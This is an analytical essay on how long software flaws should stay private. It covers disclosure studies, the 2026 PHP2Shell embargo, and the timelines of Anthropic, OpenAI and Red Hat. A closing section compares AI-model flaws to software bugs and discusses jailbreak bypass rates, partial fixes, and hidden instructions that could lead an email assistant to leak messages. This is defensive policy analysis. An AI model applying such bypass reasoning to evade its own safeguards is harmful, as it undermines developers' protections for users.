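Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks with honeypots, which are decoy computers that researchers connect to the internet and watch. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so attacks are easy to identify. The researchers had recordings from 14 honeypots, covering nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They chose 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public catalogue and searched the recordings for known signs of an attack on each one. Some of the vulnerabilities were still secret during the recordings, so the researchers could see attacks from both before and after publication. They found attacks on only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities.

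Their simplest estimate is the change in attacks on published flaws minus the change in attacks on flaws that were still secret. By this measure, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks a day on each machine.

That number is not very reliable. It is the average of eight comparisons between one period and the next. The first three were 2.58, 1.66 and 1.87, and the other five were all close to zero. Most of the 2.58 comes from a drop of 2.27 attacks a day on the secret flaws, while attacks on published flaws rose by only 0.31. The uncertainty around the earlier average for secret flaws was almost as large as the average itself, so a burst of attacks on one or two of them could account for the entire drop. A second calculation, which allowed for lasting differences between flaws, put the effect of publication at about 0.11 attacks a day. Both calculations suggest that publication brings more attacks,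 but the first estimate is nearly seven times the second.

Honeypots also miss attackers who choose a particular victim, because a decoy computer has nothing those attackers want. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used records from 11 million real computers whose owners had agreed to share data with Symantec, an antivirus company. They started with flaws that were already public and found the malicious files that exploited them. They then searched Symantec's download history for the first appearance of each file. If a file had appeared before the flaw was public, someone had been using the flaw in secret.

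Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously known were exploited that early. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest went on for about 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. Part of the increase may come from criminals repackaging the same exploit in slightly different files, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains all of it.

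Both sides of the disclosure debate can use these results. Supporters of publication can point out that attackers had nearly a year to exploit the flaws before victims knew about them. Supporters of secrecy can reply that, for 15 of the 18 flaws, the secret attacks hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, and that attacks multiplied after publication. One exception was the Conficker worm, which infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

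The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Disclosure usually comes with a patch, a name for the flaw and a lot of news coverage, and a before-and-after count can't separate their effects. The method also missed about eight known cases a year, including attacks through websites and attacks on selected targets.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, came closer to studying the choice a finder faces. They compared flaws that finders had published immediately with flaws that had gone through limited disclosure, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. All the flaws eventually became public. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper.

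Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same, so the average victim faced fewer. The attacks also ended sooner. In the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra explained that this suggests firms had protected themselves earlier, because attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working. They did not conclude that limited disclosure was better.

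An attack in the first week, when few firms have any protection, is likely to do more damage than one in the tenth, so the outcome could be worse even if the total number of attacks stays the same. The firms in the study also all had intrusion detection systems, and smaller organisations may be slower to act on a public warning. Full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people were reporting many vulnerabilities at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately strike when security staff are busy. If so, immediate publication has become riskier as AI tools have increased the number of reports.

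### A patch is also a disclosure

A patch reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the new version with the old, which is why PHP's developers wrote theirs in private. If the new version rejects very long file names, the old one probably mishandled them, even if the advisory doesn't mention it. A company that runs the program only on its own servers avoids this problem because outsiders never have a copy of either version.

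Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found some evidence that attackers learn from patches. When a flaw became public together with its patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. They concluded that the patch helps attackers build an exploit. Another possible explanation is that vendors have patches ready for the flaws that matter most, and attackers prefer those flaws too.

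It is less clear whether a patch leads to more attacks overall. In the simplest calculation, patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day. Allowing for differences between flaws changed this to an increase of 0.17. A third model, which also accounted for time, showed a sharp drop followed by a slow rise. When the patch itself revealed the flaw, this model predicted a spike in attacks and then a decline. The pattern is plausible, since attackers learn less from a patch when the flaw is already public. But the sizes are not believable, because the model predicts dozens of attacks a day on a machine for a typical flaw, whereas the honeypots recorded fewer than one.

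The reasoning behind the study is more useful than its estimates. An attacker who makes *k* random attempts can expect *k* × *n* × (1 − *θ*) successes, where *n* is the share of machines with the flaw and *θ* is the share of users who have installed the patch. If 30% of machines have the flaw and 60% of users have installed the patch, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts can expect 120 successes. A patch makes the exploit easier to build as soon as it comes out, but *θ* rises only as fast as people install it. As Arora and colleagues point out, a rise in attacks after a patch means that attackers expect many users to be slow to install it.

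Users who are slow to update are also the ones harmed in Choi, Fershtman and Gandal's model of a software company deciding whether to announce a flaw. As an invented example, suppose each customer has a 10% chance of being attacked if the company says nothing, and an announcement cuts this to zero for those who install the update but raises it to 60% for everyone else. The announcement then reduces the number of victims only if more than five-sixths of customers install the update. Those who don't become six times as likely to be attacked, even though most people would say the company acted responsibly.

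In 2025, at least two groups were exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before there was a patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Three more groups joined in after the patches came out in late July. The patches were a threat to the first two groups, but the other three may have learned how to exploit the flaws from them, although the publicity could have been enough.

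### How quickly attacks start now

Security companies now regularly publish figures on the time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack. The most detailed come from VulnCheck, which catalogues vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) added 495 from the first half of 2026. The percentages below come from these counts.

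| First known exploitation | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reported that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. The median fell mainly because attackers took up fewer flaws that were over a year old, so the drop doesn't mean that attackers are now a third faster. The share of exploited flaws that were attacked by the end of the first month hardly changed, rising from 38% to 39%. Fewer of these were attacked before publication, and more in the weeks just after.

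The CVE publication date is also only a proxy for when people learned of a flaw. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that some flaws appeared in a public advisory, were then attacked, and got a CVE entry only afterwards. In the figures, these look like attacks on undisclosed flaws, although the attackers could have read the advisory.

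Google's figures sound more alarming. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, put the mean time to exploit in 2025 at an estimated seven days before the patch's release, compared with one day before in 2024 and 63 days after in 2018. Kutscher takes this to mean that attacks routinely begin before there is a patch, which may be true, but a mean can't establish it. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after their patches and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch, the mean would also be seven days before the patch. A few long espionage campaigns could therefore produce a negative mean even if most attackers still waited for the patch.

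Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its addition to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to five in 2025. Much of the gap between five days and VulnCheck's 120 is probably because VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers start exploiting years later. Counts of exploited flaws also differ. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found 495, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found 239 and reported that the US government's list had 82.

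None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025, and AI-generated code accounted for much of the growth over the previous year. Some of that code was misleading or didn't work, so the count overstates what attackers gained. Many criminals also don't wait for published code. More than half of the 2025 vulnerabilities that ransomware gangs used became known through attacks already under way, and about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

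The rise from 9% to 15% in the first month after publication could be because AI was helping attackers turn advisories and patches into working exploits, or because more companies were watching for attacks. Kutscher did not think AI had directly caused the breaches of 2025, most of which came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

Garrity goes further and argues that AI has so far been more likely to help defenders. Of 1,061 published vulnerabilities found with AI tools, attackers are known to have exploited 14, or 1.3%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because VulnCheck gets a similar figure, 1.4%, when it divides all newly exploited flaws by all newly published ones. Flaws found with AI therefore don't seem less likely to be exploited than flaws in general. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI also has no reason to report how they found it. And the figures stop in June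 2026, before the PHP flaws of October and the release of the strongest current models.

### The attacks that nobody counts

All of these studies cover only flaws that someone eventually published, so they miss any flaw that attackers use for years without getting caught. Published flaws are a small and unrepresentative sample of the flaws people know about. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws in software, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 of them to a published CVE entry.

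Finders also choose what to publish and when. One may go public because a vendor ignored a private report, and a vendor that ignores reports is likely to be slow to patch too. Another may publish because attacks have already begun, so the attacks caused the publication. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as severity, but no catalogue records a finder's frustration with the vendor.

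Victims often don't know which flaw let the attacker in. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh explained in *Windows of Vulnerability* (2000) that most organisations don't want to report a break-in, and that an intruder with full control of a system can destroy the evidence of how they entered. Evidence is still lost because organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, and the espionage campaigns Kutscher describes stayed inside networks for nearly 400.

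These gaps probably make secrecy look safer than it is. Once a flaw is public, security companies write tools to detect attacks on it and customers start checking their machines, so some of the recorded increase in attacks after publication comes from more people looking for them. Arora and colleagues, and Bilge and Dumitras, partly avoided this problem by searching old recordings for attacks that nobody had recognised at the time. But they could search only for attacks on flaws that had since been published.

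### Are there any measurements for AI models?

There appears to be no comparable study of published flaws in AI models. VulnCheck records attacks on AI products, including tools for building models, gateways that pass requests to them, and agents, but these attacks exploit ordinary software vulnerabilities in the programs around a model. The records don't cover what happens after someone publishes a way past a model's safeguards, such as how many more people try it or how much sooner the developer blocks it.

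A developer that runs a model on its own servers could measure the effect of publishing a flaw more easily than most software companies, because every request passes through its systems. It could search old logs for a safeguard bypass and compare how often the bypass was used before and after publication, much as Bilge and Dumitras did with files. For an open-weight model, nobody has a complete set of logs to search. Until a developer publishes such a comparison, claims that publishing model flaws does more good than harm, or the reverse, rest mostly on analogy with software.

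## How long should a flaw stay private, now that AI finds flaws too?

For about a decade, people who found a flaw usually kept it private for 90 days. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, decided to cut this to 30 days for serious flaws it finds in other people's software, because it no longer expects them to stay secret for three months. Whether that is wise depends on how soon attackers would find the same flaw and how quickly someone can fix it. Attackers are probably getting faster, though nobody seems to have published a good measurement. AI also helps people write fixes, but a lot of important software depends on a few maintainers who already had too much to do.

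### What a deadline is for

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled the problem as two decisions. A planner acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, sets a protected period and publishes the flaw when it ends. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. Patching quickly costs the vendor more because it has to take people off other work. Customers are exposed for longer if the vendor delays, but it bears only part of their losses, so it typically takes longer than would be best for everyone. The planner can make delay more expensive for the vendor by threatening to publish the flaw.

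An example with invented numbers shows why the best period of secrecy is usually neither zero nor unlimited. Suppose a patch costs 3,600 units divided by the number of days the vendor spends on it, so a 60-day patch costs 60 units and a 40-day patch costs 90. Until the patch is ready, customers lose 1 unit a day if the flaw is secret, because a few attackers may find it, and 9 units a day if it is public. The vendor takes only a quarter of these losses into account.

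| Protected period | Vendor patches on | Cost of patch | Customers' losses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Day 40 | 90 | 360 | 450 |
| 20 days | Day 40 | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Unlimited | Day 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |

Immediate publication makes the vendor hurry, but it leaves customers exposed to every attacker for 40 days. With unlimited secrecy, the vendor takes twice as long as it should. The 60-day limit does best because the vendor finishes exactly on the deadline. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that the patch and the publication sometimes coincide. A 20-day limit is too short for the vendor to meet. Even with the flaw public, finishing before day 40 would cost the vendor more than it would save.

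The abstract of the 2008 paper describes two extensions. In one, the vendor also chooses how good the patch is, and a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better patch. In the other, some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature. The planner can then publish sooner, but their presence may make things worse for users who can't protect themselves.

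### How 90 days became normal

In 2000 CERT/CC began publishing flaws 45 days after it received a report, whether or not there was a patch, unless it had a good reason to wait. The 90-day deadline became influential mainly through Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including its competitors'. The team gave each vendor 90 days to fix the flaw and then published the details.

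Project Zero enforced its deadline even when Microsoft asked it to wait. In January 2015, it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Microsoft complained publicly that its customers would suffer. The next month, Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a fix on the way. It kept the deadline, and other finders copied the deadline too. A fixed deadline is easy to defend because nobody has to argue about each case, and vendors can plan around it.

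By Project Zero's own count, published in 2022, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. The deadline was in place throughout those years, so it can't explain the whole improvement, but by then vendors had years of practice at meeting it.

In 2021 Project Zero kept its 90-day deadline for vendors to write a fix but added 30 days for users to install it. If a vendor meets the deadline, the team now withholds the technical details until 30 days after the fix. Vendors get seven days instead of 90 for a flaw that attackers are already using. In July 2025 the team also began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline will expire, but gives no technical details. Companies that build on the product then know to expect a fix, and the announcement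 seemed to give attackers very little help. It may help them more now that they can ask an AI model to search the named product for flaws.

### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until an attacker finds it too. Even before AI models could search for flaws, researchers disagreed about how often this happened.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery*, found that just under 8% of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's security bulletins had more than one independent finder. This is probably an undercount, because a bulletin can credit only the people who reported the flaw. The RAND rates of under 1% in 90 days and about 6% in a year come from Ablon and Bogart's (2017) study of about 200 exploits. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports among more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in browsers,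 the Android phone system and a widely used encryption library. They estimated that 15% to 20% had a second finder within a year. For Android, the figure was about 20% within 90 days, more than 20 times RAND's 90-day rate.

The studies counted different things. Ablon and Bogart could see a rediscovery only if somebody made the flaw public, so they missed anyone else who found it and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted people who reported flaws to the developers of very popular programs, often for a reward. These people were mostly honest, and they were more likely to find the same flaws because they were searching the same code at the same time. Neither study directly measures how soon an attacker will find a flaw, which is what a planner needs to know.

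There doesn't seem to be a published rediscovery rate for 2026. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve but gives no figure. Anthropic could probably produce one, since vendors often reply that somebody else has already reported the flaw. Although one famous case can't establish a rate, the PHP flaws had more than one independent finder, and Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Patch the Planet*, an account of the response.

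There is still good reason to expect the rediscovery rate to rise. Two human experts may look at a program quite differently, but thousands of people can now give the same model the same code and much the same instructions. The rise will be uneven, because somebody else can probably repeat a search that took a model one night and a short prompt, while the old estimates may still be about right for a flaw that took an expert six months and an unusual idea. A finder can therefore partly judge the risk of waiting by how hard the flaw was to find, but a single deadline for every flaw ignores that difference.

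### What rediscovery does to the deadline

Suppose attackers find a flaw at a constant rate of *r* times a year. The chance that they find it during an embargo of *T* years is then 1 − exp(−*rT*).

| Rate *r* | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06, close to RAND's one-year figure | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 0.9, close to the 2017 Android figure | 7% | 11% | 20% |
| 2, an invented rate for flaws that AI finds easily | 15% | 22% | 39% |

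The formula is only a rough guide. At *r* = 0.06 it gives 57% over 14 years, while RAND's median was 40%. But the formula shows how much depends on the rediscovery rate, which nobody knows. Cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 saves one flaw in a hundred from rediscovery at the lowest rate and almost one in four at the highest.

A shorter deadline also means that finders publish more flaws before there is a fix. Suppose that vendors can fix all of 1,000 flaws within 90 days but only 900 within 30 days, and that they finish each fix exactly on the deadline when they can. With *r* = 2, attackers find 389 of the flaws under the 90-day limit and 152 under the 30-day limit, but under the 30-day limit finders also publish 100 flaws that nobody can fix yet. With *r* = 0.06, the shorter limit prevents only ten rediscoveries, and finders still publish 100 flaws early, which is clearly a bad trade.

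Even at the high rate, the shorter limit isn't obviously better. It prevents 237 rediscoveries, so it does more harm than good if publishing an unfixed flaw is more than about 2.4 times as bad as one attacker finding it secretly. Publishing could easily be much worse than that, since most of the secret attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found hit very few computers.

Suppose instead that the finder allows 90 days for the 100 difficult flaws and 30 for the rest. At *r* = 2, attackers find about 176 of the 1,000, and nobody publishes an unfixed flaw. A short default with a few exceptions is much better than either fixed limit if the finder can tell which flaws are difficult to fix. The vendor usually knows this better than the finder does, but has a reason to overstate the difficulty to get more time.

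Rediscovery also shortens the best deadline in the planner's example. If more attackers find the flaw on their own, so that customers lose 4 units a day instead of 1 while it is secret, the best deadline falls from 60 days to 40. A shorter deadline wouldn't help, because the vendor won't finish before day 40 whatever the planner does. A 30-day deadline would add ten days of public exposure and raise the total cost from 250 to 300. But if AI also cuts the cost of writing a patch to a quarter, the vendor can finish sooner and the best deadline falls to 20 days.

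### What happened to PHP

The two PHP flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell are a good test of a long embargo. Calif reported them on 11 August 2026, and the fix was released 71 days later, on 21 October. If attackers had been finding such flaws at a rate of two a year, they would have had a 32% chance of finding this one in that time.

Someone outside the embargo seems to have known of the flaws before it ended. According to the security companies' statements collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws against one of its honeypots on 17 October. Amazon suspected an attacker because the attempt came through a commercial service that hides its customers' addresses, but it couldn't tell how they had learned of the flaws.

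This was three days before the CVE numbers began to circulate, so that leak can't be the explanation. The attacker may have found the flaws independently, or one of the nearly 100 vendors in the embargo may have leaked information about them. The embargo should be shorter if attackers are finding flaws themselves, but should include fewer vendors if members are leaking them, even if that means some distributors aren't ready on the day of disclosure.

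Amazon saw the first of several exploits at about 02:00 UTC on 21 October, soon after the numbers were out, and more attempts followed over the next six hours. They differed enough to suggest that several groups were involved. Chainguard didn't release its fixed versions until 07:41, so that release can't have started the attempts. Dan Lorenc therefore had more reason to worry about attackers than PHP's side acknowledged. But Amazon's evidence doesn't contradict Nils Adermann's point that nobody had reported a successful attack, because Amazon didn't know whether any of these exploits would have worked on a real system.

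The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy had recently warned about this sort of race. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes his argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so an embargo protects less than it used to. Anyone who saw the leaked CVE numbers could tell that PHP was worth searching. People trying to help added to the clues by posting settings that site owners could change while they waited, because an attacker who reads advice to switch off a feature learns which feature to study. Gina Peter Banyard, one of PHP's core developers, replied to one such suggestion that only updating would fix the problem.

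PHP released the emergency fixes at 13:40 UTC, according to an EU statement reported in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). The worst fears did not come true. DreamHost, a large hosting company, had updated its whole network by the next day. Within about a week, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had confirmed that attackers had run code on one of his honeypots. By then, Wiz had seen only a limited number of attempts and knew of no public exploit that worked against any target, though some of its partners had private exploits that worked against several targets.

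Dream Research, another security group, reported that on 25 October it had found traces of what looked like a Chinese campaign that used AI. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to take full control of 25 servers, some in an environment linked to the US government.

The embargo gave companies such as Cloudflare time to prepare protections, but the low toll may also reflect that the flaws were harder to use than their severity scores suggested. Steve Bagley, a computer scientist, explained in a video that the attack works well on a quiet test server but badly on a busy one, where other visitors' requests interfere. The next flaw may not have this limitation.

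A strict 30-day deadline would have made the flaw public on 10 September, almost six weeks before the fix came out. The deadline might have sped up the fix, but probably not by much, because PHP's security staff were already putting this work ahead of everything else. A deadline would have been more useful in 2024, when no outside finder was waiting to publish and the team could keep putting off a decision. But without a known way to exploit the memory problem, a finder might have seen little reason to insist on one.

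### Anthropic's 30 days

Anthropic announced its new limits on 16 November, less than four weeks after the PHP release. They cover vulnerabilities that Anthropic finds in other people's software and reports to its maintainers, but not flaws in Claude. They apply to reports sent on or after 1 January 2027, and older reports keep their existing deadlines.

| | Old policy | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
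| Publication of high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publication if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| Turning to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic gives two reasons. Maintainers can now use models to help them write a repair, and when one model turns up a bug, there is a growing chance that someone else's model will turn it up too. The same two changes shortened the best deadline in the planner's example. But the size of each change matters, and Anthropic gives no figures for either.

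Under the policy, Anthropic will agree a separate timetable with the vendor if the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. PHP doesn't clearly belong to either group. The risk of breaking older programs, which slowed PHP's team, is common and could make a month too short for many projects. How much extra time Anthropic allows in such cases will matter more than whether the default is 30 or 45 days.

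Some vendors missed even the old 90-day limit. Anthropic is still withholding serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago. It is giving the maintainers another 30 days and will then publish the reports on its website. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. The backlog could mean that the fixes were difficult, or that vendors noticed Anthropic wasn't enforcing its deadline. If the fixes were difficult, a 30-day limit will lead Anthropic to publish more flaws before they are fixed. If enforcement was the problem, Anthropic could have kept the 90-day limit and started publishing on time.

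The new limits also exclude model findings that no person has reviewed, including results from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for checking open-source code. Zorz notes that Anthropic didn't say what deadline applies to those. This is a large gap if unreviewed findings come to outnumber reviewed ones, although it makes sense not to publish reports that may be wrong.

### OpenAI's stages and Red Hat's objection

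OpenAI drew a different lesson from PHP. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for critical flaws that affect many products at once, a five-stage process with no fixed number of days.

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also point AI models at the fix to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get an early warning. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for instance.
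3. Governments join. For PHP, these included the White House's AI task force and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.
4. Once the fix and the release plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, everyone involved publishes guidance and helps people install it.

The maintainers make the final decision about who learns of the flaw and when. They would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it, a public code change revealed it, or work on the fix stalled. The last condition would have prompted them to reconsider during PHP's long delay, but only if somebody had been responsible for noticing that work had stalled.

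The plan suits a flaw like PHP2Shell, where a hundred companies had to prepare and an arbitrary disclosure date could have come before most of them were ready. But each stage tells more people about the flaw, and OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". A process without a deadline also removes the pressure that Arora, Telang and Xu thought vendors needed. OpenAI is still asking maintainers and researchers how long the private period should last. It expects to find many more such flaws in the coming months, so a process that occupied a whole coalition for two months may be hard to repeat every few weeks.

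Red Hat, which packages and supports open-source software for businesses, has defended a slower disclosure process that people run and that depends on trust. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argued that the speed at which AI finds flaws and builds exploits can't override the need for such a process. Under an embargo, a vendor shares details of a flaw with a competitor because it trusts the competitor to keep them private, and making AI faster doesn't build that trust any sooner.

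Red Hat prefers embargoes of less than 30 days, according to its disclosure policy, and tries to keep publication dates realistic. It differs from Anthropic mainly over who chooses the date. Red Hat keeps a report confidential until everyone involved agrees when to publish, while Anthropic sets a limit in advance and then considers exceptions. Agreement works well among people who deal with each other regularly and want to keep doing so, but less well when a vendor stops answering emails. It also doesn't stop an attacker who finds the flaw during the embargo from exploiting it.

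### The people who have to write the fixes

People who set a disclosure deadline assume that the vendor could fix the flaw faster if it wanted to. That assumption is reasonable for Microsoft but much less so for a volunteer who maintains a free software library in the evenings, has no staff to move from other work, and may give up if threatened with publication.

Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, cite a count of more than 100,000 vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in its monthly release in July. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that one Anthropic model had found, but few open-source projects can add staff on anything like that scale.

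Many of the reports also turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, as most of PHP's did. In July 2026 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its bug bounty into a public and a private programme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A false report takes almost no effort to generate and may look as convincing as a real one, but someone who knows the code has to spend time ruling it out.

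This can make a short deadline meaningless. Suppose a project can handle 10 reports a month and receives 15. After six months it has 30 waiting, so a new report will wait three months to be read if the team takes them in order. A 30-day limit would expire well before then. The team can start with the reports that seem most serious, but it has to read a report to know whether the finder has exaggerated how serious the flaw is.

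Finders can take over some of this work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security firm's engineers used OpenAI's models to search 19 open-source projects with the maintainers' cooperation. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs, filed 51 public issues and proposed 64 changes to the code. A short deadline is more realistic when finders check their findings and draft repairs before sending them to the maintainer. Anthropic promises to include a patch or temporary protection where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of findings.

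The maintainer still has to decide whether to accept a patch, and that was the hard part for PHP. A shortage of specialists added to the delay, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026), and the PHP Foundation is now changing how it makes security decisions and looking for steady funding. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages for the release at short notice.

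Hurried patches can also cause damage. In one week of November, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies all had outages, which Hendrix and Faler take as a sign that the rush to patch is breaking things. This is weak evidence, since large organisations have outages anyway. But if operators come to expect security updates to break their systems, they'll wait longer to install them, and a faster fix from the developer will protect fewer people.

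## How do flaws in AI models differ from software bugs, and which should be published?

A flaw in an AI model is usually a tendency to behave badly, whereas a software bug is usually a mistake in particular lines of code. A tendency is harder to prove and remove. Many model flaws, such as a bias against certain job applicants, are useless to attackers, so finders can publish them early. A way past a model's safeguards is much more like a software vulnerability, but the fix may be incomplete, and the same method may work on other companies' models. If the model is open-weight, nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded.

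Some flaws in AI products are wholly or partly ordinary software bugs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks online. They could let an attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, treats it as an open question whether AI vulnerabilities need separate rules, since many fit existing categories. The case for separate rules rests on flaws in how the model itself behaves.

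### A flaw is a rate

Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam. Cattell and colleagues point out that a report of one missed email therefore does little to help the filter's maker, and that even thousands of such reports may lead only to some extra training data. A report that describes an easy way to get any email past the filter is far more useful, because the maker may have to change how the filter works.

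The second report is also far more useful to a spammer, at least until the maker acts on it. Knowledge of a model's ordinary errors is close to a public good, but the conflict starts when someone learns to produce those errors on demand.

Some failures are unacceptable even once, but others matter only if they happen too often, which takes statistics to prove. Suppose the developer of a medical chatbot accepts one dangerous answer in 1,000. A finder with 20 screenshots of dangerous answers hasn't shown that the chatbot exceeds that rate, because a chatbot that answers a million questions would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers at the accepted rate. If the finder asks 2,000 questions chosen at random and gets 20 dangerous answers, the true rate is probably near 1%, ten times what the developer accepts. Checking the repair takes even more work, because it takes about 3,000 random questions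 without a single dangerous answer to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

An attacker needs much less evidence, since one success may be enough. If a safeguard bypass works on 2% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. A repair that cuts the rate to 0.2% still leaves them an 18% chance. A properly repaired PHP server, by contrast, blocks the same exploit every time. Repairing a model makes knowledge of the flaw less useful to attackers but may not make it useless. The remaining 18% matters less if the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

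The harm also depends on where people use the model. Hidden instructions may do very little when they mislead a basic chatbot, but the same instructions could make an assistant with access to someone's email reveal private messages. In 2025, two British agencies raised open questions about disclosure, including how to judge a safeguard bypass without knowing where the model is deployed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

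### Repairs that only partly work

A developer can respond to a flaw by retraining the model, changing its design or, as Cattell and colleagues note, redefining what the model is for. Redefining the purpose is easy, but it does not help people who keep using the model as before. The developer can also add a filter or give outsiders less information. The first entry in the CVE catalogue for a problem caused by a machine-learning model concerned an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. An attacker with enough emails and the scores the filter had given them could build an imitation of the filter to practise on, so the remedy was to reveal less about the scores.

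People disagree about how quickly developers can repair safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, quote Google's view that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods can block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, because a filter may stop a known kind of bypass within days while the model behind it would still answer any harmful request that got through. Repairs can also involve more than one patch. When the UK's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI changed its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters, according to Burges Salmon.

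Fixing a flaw in a model can also break something that used to work. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes research on "negative flips", cases that an old version of a model got right and a new version gets wrong, even though the new one is better on average. An old flaw can return in the same way, so Cattell and colleagues want developers to keep testing for flaws they have already fixed. Attackers therefore have some reason to keep an old bypass and try it again after each update. If a finder publishes a working example the day after a fix, it may work again on a later version that loses the fix.

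In the earlier invented example with 1,000 deployers, publication did more good than harm once the share of deployers with the fix, *f*, passed two-thirds. If the fix prevents only a share *e* of the harm, then *e* × *f* has to pass two-thirds instead. A developer that hosts its own model can raise *f* from zero to one in an afternoon, so the result depends almost entirely on *e*. If a filter stops 60% of the harm, publication still does 20 units of net damage even when every customer has the filter.

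### Versions that outsiders can't see

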